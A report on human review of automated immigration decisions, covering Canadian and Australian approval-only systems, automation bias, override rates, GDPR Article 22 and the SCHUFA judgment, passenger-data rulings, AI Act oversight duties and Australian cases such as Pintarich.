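# Human Review and Veto in Automated Immigration Decisions

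## How immigration decisions are divided between software and officials

Immigration authorities decide who may visit, work, study or settle in a country, and whom to investigate, detain or remove. Many now leave part of this work to software. Some programs apply rules that officials wrote, while others apply rules derived from machine learning, which finds patterns in past data, such as thousands of earlier decisions by officers.

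Governments usually answer concerns about mistakes by pointing to human review, in which an official reviews the case and can override the software's output. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, fourteen stressed the official's discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Whether that holds for immigration depends on what each official may decide, how the office works and what happens to the cases that software gets wrong.

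Use of such software is growing. In June 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told lawmakers about plans to overhaul visa processing with AI, according to IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026). For Britain, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists tools that estimate asylum seekers' ages, summarise their interviews and prioritise immigration cases.

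### One application, stage by stage

A visitor in Canada who wants to stay longer can apply for a visitor record, the document that permits it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) handles the application, and its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes most of the steps.

The department has to confirm that the applicant is the person in the passport and in its own records. Software can help by comparing fingerprints or photographs. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, lists biometric assessment among the department's automated tasks. When an application matches a database record, watchlist entry or risk rule, the match is called a hit and the case goes to an official.

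The next step is to assess eligibility, meaning whether the applicant meets the programme's conditions. For a visitor, these typically include having enough money and a credible intention to leave. The Canadian tool sorts applications by complexity and sends complex ones straight to an officer for a full manual review. In routine cases, which an officer would very likely approve, the tool approves eligibility itself.

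An officer then runs all the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. In routine cases, the officer reviews eligibility only if they choose to, and may overturn the tool's finding. For some other types of application, IRCC automates the whole approval.

Besides approving applications, software can route them, flag them or recommend what to do with them. Routing, which officials often call triage, means separating applications that software clears from those that go to officials, or dividing applications among groups of officials. A flag is any output that marks a case for closer attention, such as a hit or a high risk rating. A recommendation proposes a particular decision or action. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) says that its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal.

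IRCC says its routing assigns files without influencing the officers who decide them, but this is disputed. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), a Canadian law firm, reads the department's AI strategy as an implicit admission that routing and risk indicators do affect the setting in which officers work. In at least one case, IRCC guards against such influence by not passing the output of its fraud-pattern tool directly to the deciding officers, who might refuse an application just because it was flagged.

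### Four ways to divide authority

Wrong refusals and wrong approvals affect different people. A wrongly refused applicant loses a trip, a job, a course or time with family. A wrong approval mostly affects the public of the receiving country, if the person does harm or ignores the terms of the stay, and the officials who must then act. Errors in enforcement are more serious, because a wrong decision to detain deprives someone of liberty and a wrong release may put others at risk. The two kinds of error also come to light differently, since applicants have every reason to complain about a wrong refusal but none to report a wrong approval.

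**Software decides everything.** The program can approve or refuse an application, and its decision takes effect without an official considering the case. Nobody is there to catch a wrong refusal, which harms the applicant, or a wrong approval, which harms the public. The advantages are that decisions are fast, like cases are treated alike, and officials who find a faulty rule can correct it for everyone at once. The usual safeguard is human review on request after the decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask.

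Under approval-only automation, a program may approve all or part of an application, but only an official may refuse it. Canada follows this rule, and so would ETIAS, the European Union's planned travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed ETIAS indefinitely, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought it unlikely to start this year. Under this rule, the only software errors that take effect unchecked are wrong approvals, which affect the state that chose the rule and its public.

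Applicants whom the software does not clear wait longer, and an official may read the missing approval as a warning. IRCC trains its officers not to treat the lack of approval as a reason to refuse an application, and it says that officers approve most such visitor-record applications. Such a tool can also treat people unequally without refusing anyone. If it clears applicants from one country more often than equally qualified applicants from another, more applicants from the second country wait longer and risk being refused by an officer.

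**Software recommends and an official decides**, so every outcome is in the official's name. The US Department of Homeland Security has cited the official's role to avoid classing some of its tools as high-risk. Froude (2026) calls this argument a fallacy in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. A person wrongly refused or detained suffers as much as before, but the blame moves to the official who agreed with the software. Green considers this shift a harm in itself because agencies and vendors can pass responsibility down to junior staff.

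Officials' real influence over decisions varies. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the rating. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it operated on its own.

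**An official decides, but another authority can block approval.** When that authority belongs to another country, its power is a national veto, which can make the deciding country refuse an application it would otherwise approve. Software may be involved earlier, for instance when a match in the other country's records prompts a consultation. The official in charge may have read the whole file, found nothing wrong, and still have to refuse. If the objection rests on a mistaken record, the applicant is still refused, and only the objecting authority, which may know little else about the case, can withdraw the objection. A veto therefore leads to more wrong refusals, but it also reduces wrong approvals, because one country's warning can protect every country the traveller would have been free to enter.

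### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Except under full automation, a person has to notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow software output without enough independent checking, makes that less likely. Green distinguishes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. An officer makes an error of omission by overlooking a forged bank statement because the software did not flag it, and an error of commission by refusing a genuine student because of a risk rating that the documents contradict. Experience does not reliably prevent automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which wrong software suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

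Rubber-stamping means accepting a recommendation without examining the case. It differs from automation bias, in which an official may read the file but give the software too much weight. Workplace conditions often cause rubber-stamping. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared and demanded repayment where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

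The same office can examine some cases and accept the software's output without review in others. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example from hiring, in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, then rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. An immigration office that read its approvals closely but clicked through its refusals would have the same defect, and would give less attention to the applicants with the most to lose.

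### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it and the person knows of both the harm and the action, is able to carry the action out, and wants to do so. In an immigration office, this means officials need authority, information, time and freedom from punishment for disagreeing.

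Authority means the power to change the result. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An official facing another country's veto is in a similar position because they can disagree with it but still cannot approve the application. Officials can also be prevented from using authority they formally have. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories. Advisers had the right to override it, but the EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

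The reviewer also needs to see the original evidence and to know something about how the software fails. British asylum officials work with AI-generated summaries of applicants' cases, and an official who reads only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

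Officers need much longer to judge whether someone intends to go home than to check a date of birth, which takes seconds. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer who spoke to New Canadian Media for *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, points to internal figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argues that at this pace a high-risk flag leads officers to look for reasons to refuse. She advocates for applicants, and the figures alone do not show which decisions were wrong. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends capping reviewers' workload for each shift and giving them no other duties during review.

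Officials may hesitate to override the software, the EDPS observes, because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. In immigration, this fear mostly discourages them from clearing people the software has flagged, since they take a personal risk by doing so but will seldom hear again about someone they wrongly refused. Under the checklist, staff should be able to halt a whole system they suspect of a fault without risk of reprisal.

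Even all of this may not be enough. Green notes that American judges were free to depart from risk scores and often did, frequently to detain people the tool had recommended for release. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that some errors may be hard to detect, however capable the reviewer. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

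### Why an override rate proves little

An override is an official's decision that departs from the software's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that officials override. The rate is easy to measure but hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it in 95% of cases. That could mean that the tool is good or that the police did not use their own judgement, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) does not claim to know which.

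The share of flags that officials override does not by itself show how well they catch the software's errors. Suppose software flags 10,000 applications and officials override 3% of the flags, or 300. If 2,000 of the flags are wrong, officials have corrected at most 15% of the wrong flags, and at least 1,700 remain. If only 300 are wrong, the same 3% could mean that officials corrected every wrong flag, or that they overrode 300 correct flags and missed every wrong one.

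| Wrong flags among 10,000 | Where the 300 overrides fall | Wrong flags corrected | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | All on wrong flags | 15% | 1,700 |
| 2,000 | All on correct flags | 0% | 2,300 |
| 300 | All on wrong flags | 100% | 0 |
| 300 | All on correct flags | 0% | 600 |

If a share *e* of the flags is wrong and officials override a share *r* of all flags, they can correct at most *r/e* of the wrong ones, or all of them if *r* is at least *e*. An override rate far below a known error rate therefore proves that review is failing, but no override rate proves that it is working. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point about accuracy. If software is right two thirds of the time, people who follow it two thirds of the time could be right in every case or in only a third of them.

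Officials need to be able to tell good outputs from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people who accept every output of an accurate system may get good results, but they are merely complying. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller count that separates following correct advice, following wrong advice, overriding wrong advice and overriding correct advice.

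Filling in those entries requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in immigration that is often impossible. A refused visitor never travels, so nobody learns whether that person would have left on time. IRCC checks whether its tools' results are consistent with those of full human review. This check measures agreement with officers, so it would miss mistakes that officers also make.

One way to address the problem is to plant errors. The EDPS checklist suggests recording an error detection rate alongside the frequency of overrides, and inserting artificial anomalies to see how accurately and quickly staff respond. Security screeners already face such a test, in which fictional threats appear among real X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. An immigration office could mix files with deliberately wrong flags into the ordinary workload and count how many its officials catch. However,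 this method covers only the mistakes that its designers thought to plant. If they believed a rule that wrongly treats a whole nationality as risky, the test would not reveal the error.

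## What European and British law counts as human involvement

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), how much an immigration authority may automate depends partly on what its officials do. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A visa refusal clearly has legal effects, but so does an approval, and the article contains no exception for favourable decisions.

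Article 22 permits solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards. Immigration authorities would normally need such a law. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, or biometric data used to identify a person.

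The EU's institutions and agencies follow a separate law, Regulation 2018/1725. Its Article 24 repeats the rule in nearly the same words, except that only EU law can authorise an automated decision. Both provisions matter for a system such as ETIAS, where an EU agency and national authorities share the work.

Neither provision defines "solely". Read literally, the word would exclude any decision in which a person took part, even if an official only approved the software's output with one click.

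### How a score can be the decision

The leading judgment on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known in court as OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The company told her the score but described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection regulator in Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA, and she then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

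In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that automatically producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court reasoned that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculated credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person. Because the judges treated the score as the decision, it made no difference that a bank employee might handle the application afterwards. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumer loans because of a low score in almost all cases. The score therefore played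 a "determining role" and affected the applicant significantly.

The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them.

The judgment makes credit scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, even if the person concerned does not object. A national law that authorises scoring must require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. It must also let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result.

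### Whether a visa flag would count

A risk flag on a visa application is much like a SCHUFA score. Software produces it from personal data, it may predict behaviour such as overstaying, and someone else makes the formal decision. However, Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. A court would need similar evidence about how visa officials use the flags.

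Refusal rates alone can mislead about how much a flag influences officials. Suppose officials refuse 95% of flagged applications and 20% of the rest. The flag may be causing the refusals, or the software may be finding applications that officials would have refused anyway. An authority could test this by giving the same flagged files to two groups of officials and hiding the flags from one group. If that group refused only 50%, the flag would be changing many outcomes, but if it also refused about 95%, the flag would be adding little. The CJEU needed no such test because the Wiesbaden court had already described how strongly lenders relied on the scores.

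The argument is weaker for a flag that only sends an application to an official for full review. A longer wait or a request for more documents may not be significant enough, and if officials approve most flagged applicants, the flag does not determine the result. The argument is also weaker when a single authority runs the software and decides the application, because that authority can explain its own flag. The gap that worried the CJEU is more likely when one body produces the flag and another handles the application.

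*Will AI "Subtly" Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?* (Gugliotta and Elbi, 2024) applies the CJEU's case law to ETIAS and the Visa Information System (VIS), the EU's shared database of visa applications. Lawmakers intended the automated processing in both systems to support officials, but Gugliotta and Elbi warn that officials may question its results less and less, until the software in effect decides. They argue that Article 22 and its counterpart for EU bodies should prohibit decisions with meaningless human involvement as well as those with none.

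Even if a court agreed that a flag was a decision, governments could keep using flags under a law with adequate safeguards. Applicants would gain the right to meaningful information about how the software produced the flag, and a way to challenge the flag as well as the refusal. That could help someone whose refusal letter gives ordinary reasons and does not mention the software.

### What reviewers of airline passenger data must do

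The CJEU has given much more detailed instructions for human review in cases about airline passengers. Passenger name records (PNR) hold booking details such as the itinerary, contact information and method of payment. EU law lets authorities screen these records for terrorism and serious crime, but not for general immigration control. As in visa screening, software produces hits and officials review them.

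In Opinion 1/15 (2017), the CJEU examined a draft agreement on sending passenger records to Canada. It reasoned that automated analysis of unverified data will always produce some errors. It therefore required the criteria used in the analysis to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and required a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities took any measure against the passenger.

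Five years later, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU applied this reasoning inside the EU, after a Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's passenger data law. Under the EU's PNR Directive, each country has a Passenger Information Unit, whose software compares bookings with databases of wanted people and with criteria written in advance, such as unusual routes. Staff review every hit individually and pass only those that need action to the police or other authorities. The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly.

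The court held that each country must give the unit that reviews the software's hits clear and objective criteria, since a reviewer's own impression is not enough. Staff use these criteria to check whether the passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software has produced a discriminatory result. If nothing supports a reasonable suspicion, they must not pass the hit on. The unit must document its reviews and have enough staff and equipment to carry them out. Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

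Passengers also need a realistic chance to challenge the result. The authorities may withhold the exact criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must explain enough for passengers to decide whether to go to court. The court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight given to each one, without human intervention or review. It might be impossible to find out why such a system produced a hit, in which case reviewers could not check the reasons for it and passengers could not contest them. The ruling does not clearly exclude a model that developers train once, test and then leave unchanged, but the same objection applies if nobody can explain that model's results.

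#### How many hits reviewers rejected

According to the CJEU, human review in 2018 and 2019 showed that the software was wrong about at least five out of six people it identified. The judges drew on a European Commission (2020) working document that gave the share of passengers at each stage. The figures below are those shares converted to numbers per 100,000 passengers.

| Year | Hits from the software | Hits remaining after review | Share rejected |
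|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 250 | 40 | 84% |
| 2019 | 590 | 110 | 81% |

The court's figure of five in six (83%) fits 2018 but is slightly too high for 2019. Reviewers rejected more than four in five hits in both years, which is good evidence that human review can work. If staff had accepted all the software's hits, the units would have passed on about five times as many people in 2019.

Many of these mistakes were probably easy to spot. The European Commission gives the example of a passenger who has the same name as someone on a watchlist, a mix-up that a date of birth can often resolve. A visa applicant's intentions are harder to check. The figures also count rejections rather than errors, so they do not show how many of the remaining 110 passengers were innocent, or how many real suspects the staff let go.

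EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that the high number of false hits shows the automated analysis to be unsuitable. The CJEU disagreed, noting that the system had identified some dangerous passengers, but it accepted that the system's suitability essentially depends on the human review working properly.

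All member states had written that review into national law by the time of the Commission's study, but four had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria. Some officials also feared that a growing number of data requests would overload the units.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that only assist officials. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing visa and asylum applications and estimating the risk a traveller poses.

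Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, meaning those who develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

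Making officials aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the bias has organisational and motivational causes as well as technical ones, yet Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness only on the provider. The provider of a visa tool can add a warning to it but cannot decide how many files an official has to finish in a day. The Act does require deployers, such as the visa office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Even so, a regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias had affected a decision, because this often requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

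Article 14 also requires a two-person check for systems that identify people from biometric data, for instance by searching a database for a traveller's face. As adopted in 2024, the rule forbids anyone to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. It does not cover ordinary risk flags on visa applications. Nor does it apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. A government can therefore remove this requirement at its own border by law, although the rest of Article 14 still applies.

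None of these oversight duties applies to immigration systems yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them shortly before they were due to start. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The dates below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) and the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

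| AI system | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for migration | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 |
| AI components of large EU databases, if in service or on the market before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The large EU databases include VIS and ETIAS. ETIAS is not yet in operation, and the end-of-2030 compliance deadline would not apply to any of its AI components that miss the August 2027 cut-off.

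### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so a decision can count as solely automated even if a human was involved. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

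The same Act relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Whether a decision counts as solely automated can determine whether it is lawful in the EU, while in Britain it mostly determines which safeguards a person receives.

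The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explained the new test in draft guidance in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists approving or refusing a visa among decisions with legal effects. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
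- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These conditions apply to every decision. An office that spot-checks one refusal in twenty has no meaningful human involvement in the other nineteen. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement either. The involvement must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did.

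The ICO's draft also excludes some automated steps. If a person sets a simple rule and software applies it, the ICO treats the decision as the person's. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept. On that reasoning, software that rejects an application because the passport has expired may only be applying an official's rule, while software that estimates the risk of overstaying makes the decision itself. A program that combines dozens of written rules to judge whether someone is a credible visitor would be harder to classify.

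The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. With Parliament's approval, ministers may also issue regulations stating that a particular kind of involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

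Different versions of the rules apply to police and intelligence work. The law enforcement version covers only decisions with adverse effects. It lets an authority withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as public security, provided it reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is not automated if the process gives someone an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody uses that opportunity.

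### Whether nominal review should count

Gugliotta and Elbi's position that a nominal review should count as no review follows from the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people from the errors and discrimination that automated evaluation can cause. An official who clicks "confirm" without opening the file gives the applicant no more protection than if the software had decided alone. If that click were enough, any agency could avoid the rule by having an official confirm decisions without reviewing them. The CJEU used similar reasoning in the SCHUFA case when it refused to let companies avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them.

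The ICO took much the same view before the law changed. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's warning that decisions might legally count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

An agency can reply that a trained official with the power to depart from a recommendation is enough. The word "solely" supports this reading, as does part of the ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, which bases the test on whether someone reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it. Training and authority are easy to verify in advance. If the law depended on how carefully an official read each file, an agency could not know which of its decisions were lawful until somebody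 investigated them. Officials who frequently agree with recommendations are not necessarily careless.

The reply is correct about agreement rates, but the power to override a decision is too weak a test on its own. Advisers in Poland's job centres had the right to override their sorting algorithm, but some managers discouraged or prohibited it. The same ICO guidance required involvement to be active and more than a token gesture. An agency can show this without reconstructing anyone's thoughts, by recording what the official opened, how long the review took and which evidence supported the result. These records are imperfect, because an official can leave a file open without reading it, but they would expose an office that allows ten seconds for each case. Campaigners' complaint to the ICO about IPIC, the Home Office tool that recommends immigration enforcement cases, raises the question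 of whether officials' involvement is more than a token gesture.

The British test and the SCHUFA judgment can also lead to different conclusions about the same office. If officials read every flagged file carefully, give the flag great weight and refuse nearly all of the applicants, their involvement could well be meaningful under the ICO's criteria. The flag might still be an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment, because it largely determines the result.

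## Laws that let a computer decide: Australia, Sweden and Finland

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, but it does not settle whether national law recognises the software's output as an official decision. Statutes usually give the power to decide to a minister or an official rather than a program. Australia authorises programs to make decisions one statute at a time. Sweden has a general permission for government agencies to automate decisions, while Finland's covers only cases that need no individual assessment.

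### Whether a decision needs a mind

The leading Australian judgment, the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), is about a tax debt. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all of the interest, which it has the power to do.

An officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with both men and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it said included interest. Celantano had not read the letter before it went out and had not meant it to mention interest. He believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest.

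Pintarich paid on time with a loan from a bank that had seen the letter. In May 2016 the tax office agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already made its decision in the letter and could not make another.

Pintarich lost by two votes to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington accepted his reading of the letter, but held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion and then express it through an outward act. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about cancelling the interest, so there was no decision on it. The two judges conceded that this might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable. But they thought a letter would rarely differ from what the official had concluded, and that an agency would usually need evidence to prove that it did.

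Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the necessary authority and was doing his job. Kerr saw no difference between Celantano's failure to check the letter and an officer dictating one, getting it back with an error and signing it unread. If agencies could disown a letter by pointing to what an officer had privately intended, nobody could rely on official correspondence. Kerr also thought that the idea of a decision had to change with technology, because departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. For the same reason, he doubted that mismatches between a letter and what the officer intended would remain rare.

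The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018, as The Tax Institute (2018) reported, so the majority's view stands.

Because an officer had handled Pintarich's request, the court did not have to rule on a system that works alone. The majority also accepted that its test might not suit every kind of dispute. The test has odd results for full automation, because software grants or refuses a visa without anyone reaching a conclusion. Without special legal authority, a grant might not be a decision, and the government could go back on it. A refused applicant might have no decision for a court to overturn. Under Kerr's approach, the output would generally stand until someone successfully challenged it, which is better for people who have relied on it.

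### Sections 495A and 495B

Australia's Parliament can pass a law that makes a program's output count as a decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that want new legislation, advises that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under an Act. According to the legal magazine LSJ, that authority has existed for immigration decisions since 2001, when Parliament added section 495A to the Migration Act.

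Section 495A lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions and exercise powers under the "designated migration law". The law then treats the minister as having made the decision, so the Pintarich objection that nobody reached a conclusion no longer applies. The program must still apply the visa criteria correctly, and a court can still find its decision unlawful.

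The designated migration law covers only part of the immigration rules, but the minister can extend it in writing. Migration Alliance's *Migration (Designated Migration Law)* (2024) describes one such extension, to visa condition 8208, which restricts the study of critical technology. The section also covers steps before an application. In the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), the immigration department cited the section as its authority for using a computer program to invite skilled workers to apply.

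Under section 495B, the minister may replace the program's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if an official certifies that the program was not functioning correctly. The minister cannot use this section to take back a visa that the program granted by mistake. The section is also poorly suited to cases where the program worked as designed but relied on an incorrect record.

### Which visas the computer grants

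The Department of Home Affairs' *FOI Request*, an answer to a freedom of information request, gives the number of automatic grants for each visa type up to 2020–21. The table shows 2018–19, the last full financial year before the pandemic. Finalised applications include refusals and withdrawals.

| Visa | Automatic grants | All finalised applications | Automatic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Travel Authority | 2,721,001 | 2,739,290 | 99% |
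| eVisitor | 787,076 | 928,429 | 85% |
| Visitor (subclass 600) | 223,280 | 2,304,471 | 10% |
| Working Holiday | 103,716 | 184,956 | 56% |
| Five-year Resident Return | 101,570 | 184,036 | 55% |
| Student | 34,933 | 457,119 | 8% |
| All types in the department's list | 4,178,343 | 7,183,111 | 58% |

The first two rows show simple electronic permissions for short visits by holders of certain passports, which account for 84% of the automatic grants. Officials still handled nine in ten applications for the ordinary visitor visa, although automatic grants of that visa had risen fivefold in two years, from 42,140 in 2016–17.

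The department stated that its systems "cannot, by design, issue refused decisions". Australia's practice is therefore approval-only, like Canada's, although section 495A allows refusals. This also explains why no minister had used section 495B between January 2010 and July 2021, since an applicant who has been granted a visa cannot receive a more favourable decision.

In October 2025 the department repeated to The Koala, an education news site, that computers never refuse visas (*Home Affairs Confirms Computer-Assisted Processing Used in Student Visa System*). It also said that it uses "risk settings" to decide how closely to examine each group of applications, but it does not publish the criteria.

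The Indian Sun's *Approved in under a minute* (2026) contradicts this. The community newspaper describes a system, introduced in March 2026, that can grant or refuse a visitor visa in under a minute. It cites no official source for the automatic refusals, and it also reports that the system refers doubtful applications to officers. Without confirmation from the department, the article is weak evidence that the policy has changed.

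### A visa that ended automatically

Decisions other than refusals can also harm an applicant. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) examines the case of "Mr D", who was living in Australia on a bridging visa while he sought protection. The department had refused him protection, but one division of a tribunal set the refusal aside and told the department to reconsider. Three months later another division, handling his family's applications, found that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because his case had already gone back to the department.

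Staff recorded the finding of no jurisdiction but left out the reason. The department's system then ended his bridging visa in October 2023 under a rule for people who have not made a valid application for review. His employer suspended him, and the family had no income for over two months.

Officials had several chances to correct the error. Mr D's lawyer sent them the tribunal's decision, but they told Mr D to apply for a new visa. They rejected his first application on the false ground that he had no valid protection claim pending. They rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, although the cancellation was unlawful and the department had documents proving it. A third application succeeded.

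The department accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including an apology and a review of its safeguards. Its response described an administrative error that led to the visa "ceasing", while the Ombudsman called the same event an unlawful decision by an automated process. The department's assurance about refusals can therefore be accurate and still omit some automatic outcomes that hurt people. The rule involved no discretion, and the software applied it to an incomplete record.

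### Australia's unfinished reform

Australia has many laws like section 495A but no general rules on how agencies should use them. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information, counted 64 statutes that authorise automated decisions at 23 agencies. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* found that only four of these agencies disclosed their use of automation in the information they must publish about their work. None had published a policy on it. Some of the others may not use their powers, but the public cannot easily find out.

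The royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful debt recovery scheme, recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in July 2023. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on one (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which would create a mandatory framework. The bill would require agencies to tell people when automation determined an outcome, and would give officials the power to override it, according to a news article on Kate Chaney's website (2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own plan.

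From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they automate that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. The duty extends to some decisions that are only partly automated, according to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*. People will be able to learn that a system exists, but they will not gain a right to human review.

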